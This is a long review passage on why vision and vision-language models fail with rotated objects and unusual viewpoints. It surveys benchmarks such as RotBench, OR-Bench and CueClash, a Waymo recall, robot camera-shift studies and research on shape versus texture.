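O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether different training could close this gap. In their test, the task was to look at an object and pick which of two other images showed it from a new angle. The wrong image always showed a different object from the same category, such as another chair, so knowing the category did not help. All the objects were plain grey.

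People got 89% right, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 70%. Random guessing would get 50%. The researchers then trained networks on 50 views of each of about 30,000 objects. The most successful, a 3D Light Field Network, learned to take one view of an object and draw it from another angle. It scored 89% or 93%, depending on which part of the network the researchers used for the comparison.

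Practice on grey objects can't explain this result. The same types of network, trained on the same objects but without linking different views, all scored below 60%, worse than the ImageNet networks. A standard ResNet-50 that learned to give similar outputs for different views of an object reached 86%, so a special 3D design was not essential.

The networks trained on several views did much worse on cars, planes or chairs when researchers left that category out of the training. On abstract shapes, the best of these networks got 64% right and people got 65%. This similar accuracy is weak evidence that the network solved the task as people do, because its successes and failures matched people's no better than chance.

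### A model that matches people on MOCHI

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested models trained on whole scenes. These models receive several photographs of the same place and learn to predict where each camera stood and how far away everything is. The researchers did no further training for MOCHI. They gave each model two images at a time and recorded its confidence in its distance estimates. Confidence should be high if both images show the same object, so they chose the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

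One of these models, VGGT, scored 83.0% on the scale where 0 is chance, compared with 78.9% for people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other three multi-view models did not reach the human level. DINOv2-Large, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5% when the researchers compared its outputs for separate images. VGGT's gain over DINOv2 may come partly from its training and partly from processing two images together, but the study doesn't separate these effects.

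VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would find hard. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence. People got 63.0% right in the group with the lowest confidence and 92.5% in the group with the highest. Across the groups, the correlation between VGGT's confidence and people's accuracy was 0.83.

To predict people's reaction times, the researchers looked for the first of the model's 24 layers at which its answer was correct and stayed correct. The later this layer was, the longer people took, from about 3.2 seconds on average for the fastest group of trials to 4.2 seconds for the slowest. The correlation was 0.80, but it and the reaction times are based on averages over groups of trials, which hide most of the variation between single trials. After the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation with reaction time was only 0.16.

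Even a strong correlation would not show that VGGT works like human vision. VGGT processes its input in a single pass through its layers and makes no eye movements. As Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa acknowledge, the match in timing may only mean that the same trials are difficult for both people and the model.

### What matching shows that naming does not

A model can fail a naming test because it never learned the label well or because it gives its answer in the wrong form. A matching test avoids both problems. It also works with abstract shapes that have no name, so people can't rely on years of experience with chairs and buses. Success means the observer can find something about an object that stays the same when the view changes and distinguishes it from similar objects.

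However, matching doesn't require knowing what the object is. VGGT, which outputs distances and camera positions, might match two views of an overturned bus without identifying either as a bus, and a classifier might label both views "school bus" without telling whether they show the same one. MOCHI also has no upright control, so its scores don't show how much an unusual view lowers accuracy. A matching test always supplies a second view, whereas a driver who meets an overturned bus has to recognise it from memory.

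## Do the models now in use still fail?

Current models still fail on some tasks. The best models tested in 2026 can nearly always tell that an object has turned, but they are poor at judging how far, and even worse at predicting how it would look from another side. How often they misname a turned object is less clear, because most of the newer tests don't measure this.

A model can have one of these abilities without another, so failure at one task is weak evidence of failure at another. For example, a model might correctly identify an overturned school bus but be unable to say which side it is lying on. Or it might describe the bus's position correctly but fail to work out what the bus would look like back on its wheels.

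### Naming a turned object

The best vision-language models that Ollikka and colleagues tested in 2024 named turned objects almost as well as people did. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from a test similar to naming. Part of its benchmark, ROTOUT-Bench, uses 68 web pictures that mean something different upside down, such as drawings with two interpretations. Nine small open models answered questions about each picture upright and upside down, and all nine scored 12 to 19 percentage points lower on the upside-down version. One of the newest, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, fell from 73.5% to 57.4%.

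The right answer changes when the picture turns, and the second meaning may be harder to spot, so these results are not accuracy drops against an upright control. The scoring, which checks answers for accepted keywords, may also be too crude to separate good models from weak ones, since the oldest of the nine models, LLaVA-1.5, scored highest on the original pictures.

### Which way up is this photograph?

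*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report a picture's orientation. The researchers rotated each of 350 photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked models to choose among these four angles. An annotator had first removed pictures that look much the same at every angle, such as a tabletop seen from above, and three people then checked the doubtful cases.

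The team had human scores for 50 of these doubtful pictures, and tested the most expensive models only on that subset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, without any extra prompting:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
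| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the team dropped any picture that two or more of its checkers got wrong, but that can't explain a gap this large.

Most of the larger models could identify upside-down pictures, but none could reliably distinguish clockwise from counterclockwise quarter turns. A model that detected only that a picture was on its side, and chose the direction at random, would average 50% accuracy over the two quarter turns. GPT-5 averaged exactly 50%, o3 about 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%.

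Niu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between just "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise". It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise. Captions, depth maps and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference to results on the main test.

The team did find a workaround that helped, which was to turn each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, ask GPT-4o about all four versions, subtract the added angle from each answer and take a majority vote. GPT-4o then got 80 to 88% right in every orientation. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o is good at both. But the method takes four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

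RotBench measures how well models identify a photograph's orientation, not how well they recognize what is in it. A model that gets the angle of a sideways photograph wrong may still name everything in it. The benchmark also uses only in-plane rotations.

### How far has the object turned?

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied out-of-plane rotation with a benchmark called OR-Bench. It uses 73 products that Amazon photographed on a turntable every 5 degrees. The team excluded products that look the same from several sides. Twelve models answered 2,109 questions, and five people each answered a sample of 628. The objects stay upright and turn only about their vertical axis, which is the mildest kind of rotation in most earlier studies.

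| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 42.0% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it under, exactly or over 90 degrees? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 27.2% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which pair of images shows the larger turn? | 33.3% | 49.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
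| Which image shows the side named? | 33.3% | 68.5% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Which image shows the object after a given turn? | 25.0% | 36.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Models could have reached their near-perfect scores on the first question without any grasp of the object's shape. If the object had not turned, the two images were identical, so a model only had to check for any difference between them.

That check would also explain many of the other scores. The nine angles, from 0 to 180 degrees, came up equally often. A model that answered 0 for identical images and 90 for everything else would get two of the nine angles right, or 22.2%. Four of the twelve models scored exactly 22.2%. On the question about small, medium and large turns, the same strategy would score 44.4%, because 60, 90 and 120 degrees all count as medium. GPT-5.4 scored less than 9 points above 44.4%, and ten of the other eleven models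 scored below 44.4%.

The team limited answers to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left almost no room for written reasoning. GPT-5.4 might do better with a higher limit, though step-by-step reasoning barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the open models. Its average over all the tasks rose from 46.8% to 47.1%.

### Why so many answers are 90 degrees

Wang, Cai and colleagues found that 92 to nearly 100% of three open models' answers to the nine-angle question were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, although only a third of the correct answers were. The team calls this *canonical-angle collapse*. It also affects commercial models, though the newest one less. These three angles made up 82.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 68.9% of GPT-5.4's.

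The open models answered 90 degrees on 67 to 75% of the questions, and that answer was right only about 13% of the time. Rounding to the nearest of the three angles can't explain this, because a model that rounded would answer 0 for a turn of 30 degrees and 180 for a turn of 150, where the open models mostly answered 90. People's mistakes were usually near misses, such as 30 degrees for 45.

When the team removed the images and left only the text of the question, at least 97.5% of the answers were still 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The preference for these angles therefore seems to come largely from language, perhaps because they are so common in the models' training text. The images mainly helped the models recognise when nothing had been rotated.

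### Information that models encode but do not use

A wrong answer could mean that a model has lost the information about the turn, or that it has the information but doesn't use it. To find out which, the team used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They tested each probe on objects it had not been trained on, and scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

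On the question about small, medium and large turns, probes of the last internal state before the answer scored 15 to 32, which was 17 to 19 points above the models' own answers. On the exact angle, the probes were hardly better than the answers. The three open models therefore seem to encode roughly how far an object has turned but use it poorly, and to encode the exact angle only weakly.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the same task, using other objects from the same benchmark. Probes trained on a different collection of photographs still beat the models' answers by 4 to 23 points. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's internal activations.

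Wang, Cai and colleagues used this finding to build a repair called RotationCue. A small added decoder network reads an early layer of the model's image encoder for both pictures and predicts whether they show the same object, whether the object has turned, and whether the turn is small, medium or large. The software then adds this prediction to the question as text, without changing the model.

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on small, medium and large turns rose from 40.7% to 66.7%. Its average over all eight tasks (the table above omits the task of giving the exact angle without answer options) rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for GPT-5.4 and 81.8% for people. When the correct description replaced the decoder's prediction, the average reached 65.3%, still below the human level even with perfect information about the rough size of the turn.

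Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of data worked less well. The average rose only to 51.2%, and scores on three other spatial tests fell by 4.5 to 8 points. But RotationCue's decoder was trained specifically to judge turns, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven. Its results also don't show whether it would help with an object that has tipped over.

In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) looked for pose information in image encoders alone, without a language model. They rendered 125 objects in 162 known poses each and tested 31 encoders from ten families, including CLIP and DINOv2. For each new image of an object, they checked whether the renders with the most similar features also had a similar pose.

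On average, 8% of the five closest matches were more than 90 degrees away from the right pose when the new image was a render, compared with 44% when it was a real photograph. So the encoders encode information about pose, although hardly any of them were trained to do so. But clutter, lighting and occlusion make the pose much harder to recover.

Larger encoders were not reliably better. A DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters did as well on photographs as a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion. For 22 of the 31 encoders, features from around the middle of the network matched renders best, and the last layer was almost never the best. A system that uses only the last layer may therefore lose some of the pose information. PoseBench tests features rather than answers, so it can't show whether a vision-language model built on such an encoder would use those features.

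### Finding the front of an appliance

To determine how an object has turned, a model must first identify the object's front, and models have clearly improved at this. *VISTA* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models six views each of ten household appliances and 58 of their parts, and asked for the front and the top. GPT-5.4 found the front in 92.65% of the 68 cases, compared with 55.88% for GPT-4o. Both found the top more than 90% of the time.

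The cases are not independent, because many of the parts belong to the same appliance and may face the same way. The two models are also much closer on the OR-Bench question about named sides, where GPT-5.4 led by about 7 points. In that question, the model gets one labelled view, such as the front, and must find another, such as the left, so knowing which side is the front is only part of the task.

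### Predicting an unseen view

For the last question in the OR-Bench table, the model is given one view of an object and a rotation, such as 150 degrees clockwise, and has to predict which of four images shows the result. GPT-5.4 got 37.5% right and people got 87.2%. GPT-4o, released almost two years before GPT-5.4, got 36.5%, so the newer model was hardly any better at this task.

ROTOUT-Bench tests models on 342 short strings of characters that become other readable characters when turned upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Six of the nine models read both versions of the strings with at least 93% accuracy. When the models saw only the original and had to predict the upside-down version, the best of the nine was right 6.14% of the time.

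The high reading scores don't show that these models can read upside-down writing, because the turned strings also look like ordinary text. The failure isn't purely visual, since the models had the same trouble when the researchers typed the string into the question instead of showing a picture. To answer, a model has to replace every character and reverse the order, which is difficult for a language model that processes text in pieces of several characters.

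In a third task on ROTOUT-Bench, which involves no strings, the model sees one of the web pictures and has to pick its upside-down version from four candidates. Guessing would get 25%, and the nine models scored between 18% and 26%. All nine are small, and larger commercial models might do better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B. When the model was predicting a turned string, its state came close to its state when reading the turned image, but its output still favoured the original string. The OR-Bench probes gave a similar result, with part of the relevant information present internally but not reflected in the answer.

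### Gaps that point towards the camera

Foreshortening also affects the gap between two objects. If one stands behind the other, the gap can look too narrow for something that would easily fit through it. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used such gaps to test whether models judge the real layout of a scene or only how it looks in the picture.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all wrongly answered that a pink cube in one of the rendered scenes would not fit between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube measures 1.12 units on the ground and the gap 1.85, so it would fit. But the cube is much nearer the camera, so it looks wider than the gap in the picture, at 132 pixels to 60.

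Dan built the benchmark so that comparing widths in the picture gives the right answer exactly half the time. For objects that really did fit, the models' accuracy over three levels of difficulty was:

| Model | Gap looks wide enough | Gap looks too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99% | 58% |

Most of the gaps that look too narrow run along the line of sight. Guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%, so GPT-5.5's 19% means it usually went by the widths in the picture. It got that score at a low reasoning setting. A high setting raised its accuracy from 33% to 57% on all the misleading "fits" questions of medium difficulty, which also include objects that look small enough but are not.

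The models had little trouble with the reasoning. When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' coordinates on the ground and defined each spatial relation exactly, all three answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Their errors arise mainly when they have to work out the layout from the picture.

A second camera view helped two of the models. Over all five relations in the benchmark, Opus 5.5 was 21 points more accurate when the picture's cue was right than when it was misleading, and the extra view cut this gap to 3 points. The gap fell from 25 points to 9 for Gemini, but only from 35 to 30 for GPT-5.5.

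People might make some of the same mistakes, since they too underestimate lengths along the line of sight. When Dan asked the models to draw maps of the scenes from above, Opus 5.5 corrected for this shortening about as much as people viewing real scenes did in earlier research. CueClash therefore shows that the models follow the picture, but not that people would do better.

### Two cars and a towed pickup

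A driverless car has to identify a vehicle, then work out where it is and where it will go next. The collisions in which two Waymo cars hit the same pickup show how an unusual pose can cause trouble at one of the later steps.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the collisions happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

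Waymo says in the filing that its software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". It does not claim that the cars failed to see the pickup or mistook it for something else. Its chief safety officer blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. The filing gives no technical cause, but a plausible guess is that the software expected the pickup to move in the direction its wheels or body pointed. Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

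### Overturned vehicles

Published figures on how often current detectors miss overturned vehicles are hard to find. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) simulates a real crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla hit a truck lying across a highway. But the simulation was meant to test a method for detecting faults in a driving system's perception, not to measure how often a detector misses such trucks.

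*Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows examples of four detectors failing on dashcam videos of accidents. All four missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in a distorted posture, and some labelled cars and buses as trucks. The examples were selected, so they don't give a failure rate, and none of the detectors is recent.

The most relevant result is still from 2018, when YOLOv3 failed on nearly all of the school bus renders that Alcorn and colleagues gave it. They had picked poses that fooled another model, so the result can't be used to predict how often a modern detector would miss a real bus on its side. Companies that run driverless cars probably have better data from their own fleets and simulators, but they publish little of it.

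Other sensors make a wrong label less dangerous. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so both can detect something solid blocking the lane even if the camera software can't identify it. Video also shows how an object is moving, which for the towed pickup was better evidence than the direction it faced. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, but the collisions still happened because the software also has to interpret the measurements correctly.

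### Robots with a moved camera

There is more public evidence on robots, because moving a camera in a laboratory is cheap and safe. Moving the camera changes the pose of every object in the picture. *LIBERO-Plus* and *LCLA* had already found that this lowers success rates, and newer work confirms it for newer models.

*VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports simulated tests of π0.5, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions. Even with four camera views, π0.5's average success rate fell by 16 points when the cameras moved to positions absent from training. The paper's own model, which adapts to different camera set-ups, lost only 0.8 points.

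The effect depends on how much precision a task needs. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports real-robot tests with the camera in a position not used in training. A robot trained on a mixture of other views succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand, where the gripper has to line up precisely with the headphones. The paper's training method raised this to 14 of 30, and succeeded in all 30 attempts at an easier task with a laptop lid.

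The camera may also move while the robot is working. In tests for *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), a person held the camera during the task. Even with a method designed to handle changing views, the robot succeeded 43% of the time on average across simulated and real tasks, 15.6% less than with a fixed camera. The researchers suspect that motion blur was partly responsible.

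A change of view also affects models that monitor a robot instead of controlling it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, showed models a demonstration of a task's key steps and then a single image, and asked what percentage of the task was complete. GPT-5's average error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 when the image came from a different camera than the demonstration. The model ordered the stages just as well from either camera, so the new view mainly made its estimates less precise. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's error more than doubled, from 21.4 to 45.7.

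Unlike a classifier with a single photograph, a robot can often look again from a better position. Jia and colleagues measured how much this could help in a simulation where models set the controls of household appliances. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 45.8% of attempts with a fixed camera and 81.9% when a planning program chose the view for each step. The program had full 3D models of the appliances and knew which part mattered, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would probably gain less.

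## Why do models fail when an object is turned?

Models may fail on turned objects because they saw too few of them in training. They may also rely too much on local details, such as a row of windows, and too little on overall shape, so that turning the object can hide or rearrange the details they use. There is evidence for both explanations, and they are compatible. If nearly every bus in the training photographs is upright, a network can learn to recognise buses from a few details visible in that position, and nothing in its training will correct this.

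The difference between these explanations still matters for choosing a fix. If models fail because their training pictures lack unusual views, adding pictures of overturned buses should fix the problem. If they fail because they rely on local detail, training them to use shape might help even if every picture is upright.

### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | If views are missing | If the model relies on local detail |
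|---|---|---|
| Train on more varied views but no more images | Accuracy on turned objects rises | It rises only if the model learns to use other features |
| Turn the object but keep the details in sight | Accuracy still falls | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Change the surface of an upright object | No prediction | Accuracy falls |
| Compare models that use overall shape more or less, after training on the same views | Similar drops | Smaller drops for those that use shape more |

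Reliance on texture alone is unlikely to be the cause, because an object's texture mostly stays the same when the object is turned. A bear has fur on every side, so a network that recognised bears purely by their fur should still recognise one on its back. Turning a bus is more likely to cause errors, because its windows and wheels are visible only from some directions.

Hidden details can't be the whole cause either. An in-plane rotation hides nothing, yet most of the networks that Abbas and Deny tested did only slightly better on in-plane rotations than on other rotations. A network might recognise a horizontal row of windows but not a vertical one. It would then be relying on local detail but failing because it had rarely seen that detail at that angle, so both explanations would be partly right.

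### Seen from the front, tested from the side

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested the missing-views explanation by checking whether a network trained on only front views of a Ford Thunderbird and only side views of a Mitsubishi Lancer would recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

They arranged their images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They set aside one cell in every row and column for testing and trained networks on some of the remaining cells. When they trained on more cells, they took fewer images from each to keep the total the same, so any improvement had to come from variety.

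One dataset had rendered street scenes with five car models, seen from five ranges of angles between front and side. Another had photographs of toy vehicles in six categories, taken from six directions. Two more had handwritten digits, one with nine positions and the other with nine sizes. The networks started from random weights, so they could not have learned the missing views in earlier training. They predicted both the category and the viewpoint, and the main score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies.

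On all four datasets, the score on unseen combinations rose substantially as training included more combinations. The score on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat, because each category now looked more varied. The separate accuracies for category and viewpoint did not always rise with each increase in combinations, which the team attributes to the random choice of combinations.

When training includes more cells, some may simply be closer to the test view. To check this, the team ran a version that started with the closest angles and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

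They also trained the networks on cars seen from the front to the side, then tested them on views from the side to the back, which this time had not appeared in training for any car. Accuracy at naming the car model again rose with variety in training. But a car's rear half has much the same outline as its front half, so this is an easier test than showing the underside.

These results support the missing-views explanation, but the objects all stood on their wheels and the viewpoints differed mainly in compass direction. Also, every viewpoint in the main test appeared in training with some category, whereas a photo collection may have almost no upside-down objects of any category.

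### One network or two

Madan and colleagues also compared a network that shared its layers between the two tasks with a pair of separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, but the separate networks did far better on unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell gradually as the tasks shared more layers. Separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a very wide shared one, so size does not explain the difference.

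The team's explanation is that generalisation depends on specialised neurons, which respond to one category from every viewpoint or to one viewpoint whatever the category. For a category neuron, they measured selectivity S and invariance I as

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{max} - a_{min})$$

where â is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category, ā is its average for the others, and a_max and a_min are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. The specialisation score is the square root of S × I.

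Suppose a neuron's average activity is 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.2 for other cars, so that S is 0.6. If its activity for Thunderbirds stays between 0.7 and 0.9 from every angle, I is 0.8 and the specialisation score is 0.69. If the activity instead ranges from 1.0 at the front to 0.1 at the side, I is 0.1 and the score drops to 0.24, even though the averages are the same. This second neuron would be of little use for naming a Thunderbird seen from the side.

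Specialisation in the last convolutional layer rose with the number of combinations and was higher in separate networks. Accuracy on unseen combinations followed much the same pattern. This is a correlation, and showing that the specialised neurons cause the accuracy would require changing them directly.

The advantage of separate networks is more relevant to robots and cars, which have to identify an object and determine which way it faces. It can't explain why ordinary ImageNet classifiers fail, since they only have to identify the object, not its pose.

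### Can a model learn about buses from trucks?

Companies can't photograph every kind of object in every pose, so it matters whether a model that has seen overturned trucks can apply what it learned to buses. A simple theoretical case shows why this might fail. Take a model that gives each new image x the label of the most similar training image, using a fixed measure of distance d. It recognises an overturned bus only if

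$$\min_{u\,\in\,\text{buses}} d(x,u) < \min_{u\,\in\,\text{others}} d(x,u)$$

Suppose a model labels a picture of an overturned bus by finding the nearest training picture. If the nearest upright bus is at a distance of 5 and the nearest upright truck is at 6, the model correctly labels it a bus. If someone then adds overturned trucks to the training set, and the nearest is at a distance of 3, the model will call the bus a truck. The new pictures cause this error because the overturned bus looks more like an overturned truck than like an upright bus.

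A real network can avoid this problem because it learns its own features, and therefore its own measure of similarity. Training on trucks might teach it features that stay the same when a vehicle tips over. These features help it recognize tipped buses only if they also distinguish buses from trucks. In theory, though, an extremely wide network can train with very little change to its features, and it then behaves much like a model with a fixed measure of similarity.

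A network does not have to learn an invariance that is built into it. In their test with digits in nine positions, Madan and colleagues removed the network's final pooling step, which combines responses from all positions. The network's accuracy at naming digits in unseen combinations then fell to baseline, so its success with new positions had depended on this built-in step. Standard networks have no similar step for handling rotation, such as when a bus tips over.

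O'Connell and colleagues' matching test showed that it also matters whether training links the different views of an object. Missing views are therefore only part of the problem, because a network may be trained on the views without learning what they have in common.

### Silhouettes and rearranged parts

The local-detail explanation goes back to experiments on older convolutional networks. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled object silhouettes with surface texture from other objects. Shape had some influence on how a network labelled man-made objects, but little or none on how it labelled animals.

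Baker and colleagues then rearranged silhouettes to keep their local features but destroy their overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the team instead kept the overall shape and added tiny serrations along its edge, people had no difficulty, but the networks' accuracy fell below chance, according to a summary in Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*. Baker's team concluded that the networks had access to relations between nearby edges but not to the shape of the whole object.

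In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the networks. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of this method in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*: the flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in how the parts fit together.

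Neither study turned whole objects, so it is unclear what their results imply for pose. If networks ignored how parts are arranged, they should be unusually good at recognising an upside-down bus, which still has all its parts, but they are not. They may tolerate parts in the wrong place but not parts at the wrong angle. Flipping half an animal leaves its legs vertical, while turning the picture on its side makes them horizontal.

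### Cats that look like chain mail

Similar failures still occur in newer networks. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, turning some into black silhouettes and others into patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third group, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the object's internal details but destroyed its usual outline.

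According to the news agency dpa-AFX's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, none of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. People always did better than the networks when only the silhouette could identify the object. Models trained on images and text generally came closer to people's accuracy, but lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

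In a follow-up, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most models could not, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes.

All four of these are ImageNet labels, and a cat made of crosses does look a bit like chain mail. A classifier that must choose one label can't output both the cat and the pattern, so the follow-up shows that the pattern outweighed the outline in the models' answers, but not that the models failed to detect the outline at all. It also didn't test images of a cat with ordinary fur lying on its back.

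### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a model can't pass by recognising textures or local details. They used an image generator to make 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, when rearranged. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a model can only distinguish the objects by how the patches are arranged.

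A model scores a point only if it gets both pictures of a pair right. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%. This test differs from the usual ones that set shape against texture, where a model's shape score can rise just because it has got worse at using texture.

The results varied enormously across 86 models:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram score |
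|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The published scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 72, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger. The best models came close to human scores. BagNet, a network limited to small regions of an image, scored near chance, so the joins between patches apparently aren't enough to solve the task.

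Methods meant to make networks prefer shape, such as training on photographs repainted in artistic styles, increased shape preference on the older measure but hardly raised anagram scores. The two measures had a correlation of 0.64 across all the models, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

The team also looked at how DINOv2 solves the task. When they let each image patch draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, the anagram score dropped sharply, especially in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches made little difference. These results suggest that DINOv2 combines information from across the image.

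So it is no longer true that vision models generally ignore overall shape. But the arrangement of parts in a picture is not the same as an object's three-dimensional shape. When a bus turns end-on, its outline in the image changes completely, so a model that has learned the usual outline well could still fail. DINOv2, for instance, was far behind people at matching objects across views on MOCHI.

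SigLIP is a more encouraging example. It did well on anagrams, and a version of it named turned objects better than the average pure vision network in Ollikka and colleagues' test. But SigLIP was also trained on far more images than most of those networks, so its sense of shape may not be the reason. A stronger test would compare anagram scores with accuracy drops across all 86 models, controlling for the amount of training data.

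### Is the design to blame, or the training?

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape because of how they are built, and that more data or more varied images won't change this. In Kayyam's view, recognising overall shape requires new designs that combine information across the whole image.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes part of the premise. Its experiments weaken one type of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy falls, rather than setting two cues against each other. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Networks also relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite and aerial images.

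Fu and colleagues offer good evidence that design matters, because they trained two models on the same 3D objects. The objects had no texture and consisted only of points scattered over their surfaces. When 20% of the points remained, a model that compares each point with similar ones got 48.6% of upright objects right. A transformer that gradually merges points into larger regions got 87.1%, about the same as people. The researchers traced most of the difference to the merging. However, the transformer also had five times as many parameters, and recognizing objects from fewer points is a different problem from recognizing them in unusual poses.

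Training also appears to matter. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models* that networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces could hardly recognise faces from their geometry alone, but networks fine-tuned only on faces without texture readily recognised textured ones. Networks trained on ordinary coloured faces relied less on texture when they were also trained to recognise emotions.

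O'Connell and colleagues' ResNet-50 also counts against the strong form of Kayyam's claim. It is a standard convolutional network, yet it nearly equalled people at matching views after training on grey objects, which had no texture it could use. This suggests that convolutional networks can learn a good deal about shape when no easier cue will solve the task. They seldom need to on ImageNet, because local details are usually enough to name an upright object.

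### Changing texture, shading and view together

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) varied surface and viewpoint independently. They took 100 3D models from ten categories, such as elephants and mugs, and rendered each from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart. They then applied each of 100 textures to every view, so an elephant might have the surface of a butterfly. This produced 120,000 images.

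Each image had two versions. One kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, which are cues to its 3D shape. The other was a flat silhouette filled with the same texture.

The test covered five networks: three versions of ResNet-50 with different training and two transformers, ViT and Swin. On average, they classified more images by shape than by texture: 35% versus 27% for flat images, and 46% versus 19% for shaded ones. People identified the shape much more often, in 87% of flat images and 92% of shaded ones.

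The instructions don't explain the gap, although the researchers told people to go by shape and the networks gave their usual answer. Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would have reached only about 62% on flat images.

The result most relevant to pose is that shading helped people when the object faced away, but helped the networks more when it faced the camera or stood in profile. The team called the first kind of view noncanonical and the second canonical. In canonical views, people got 95% right with or without shading. In noncanonical views, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained 12 points in canonical views and 8 in noncanonical ones, and all five gained more in canonical views.

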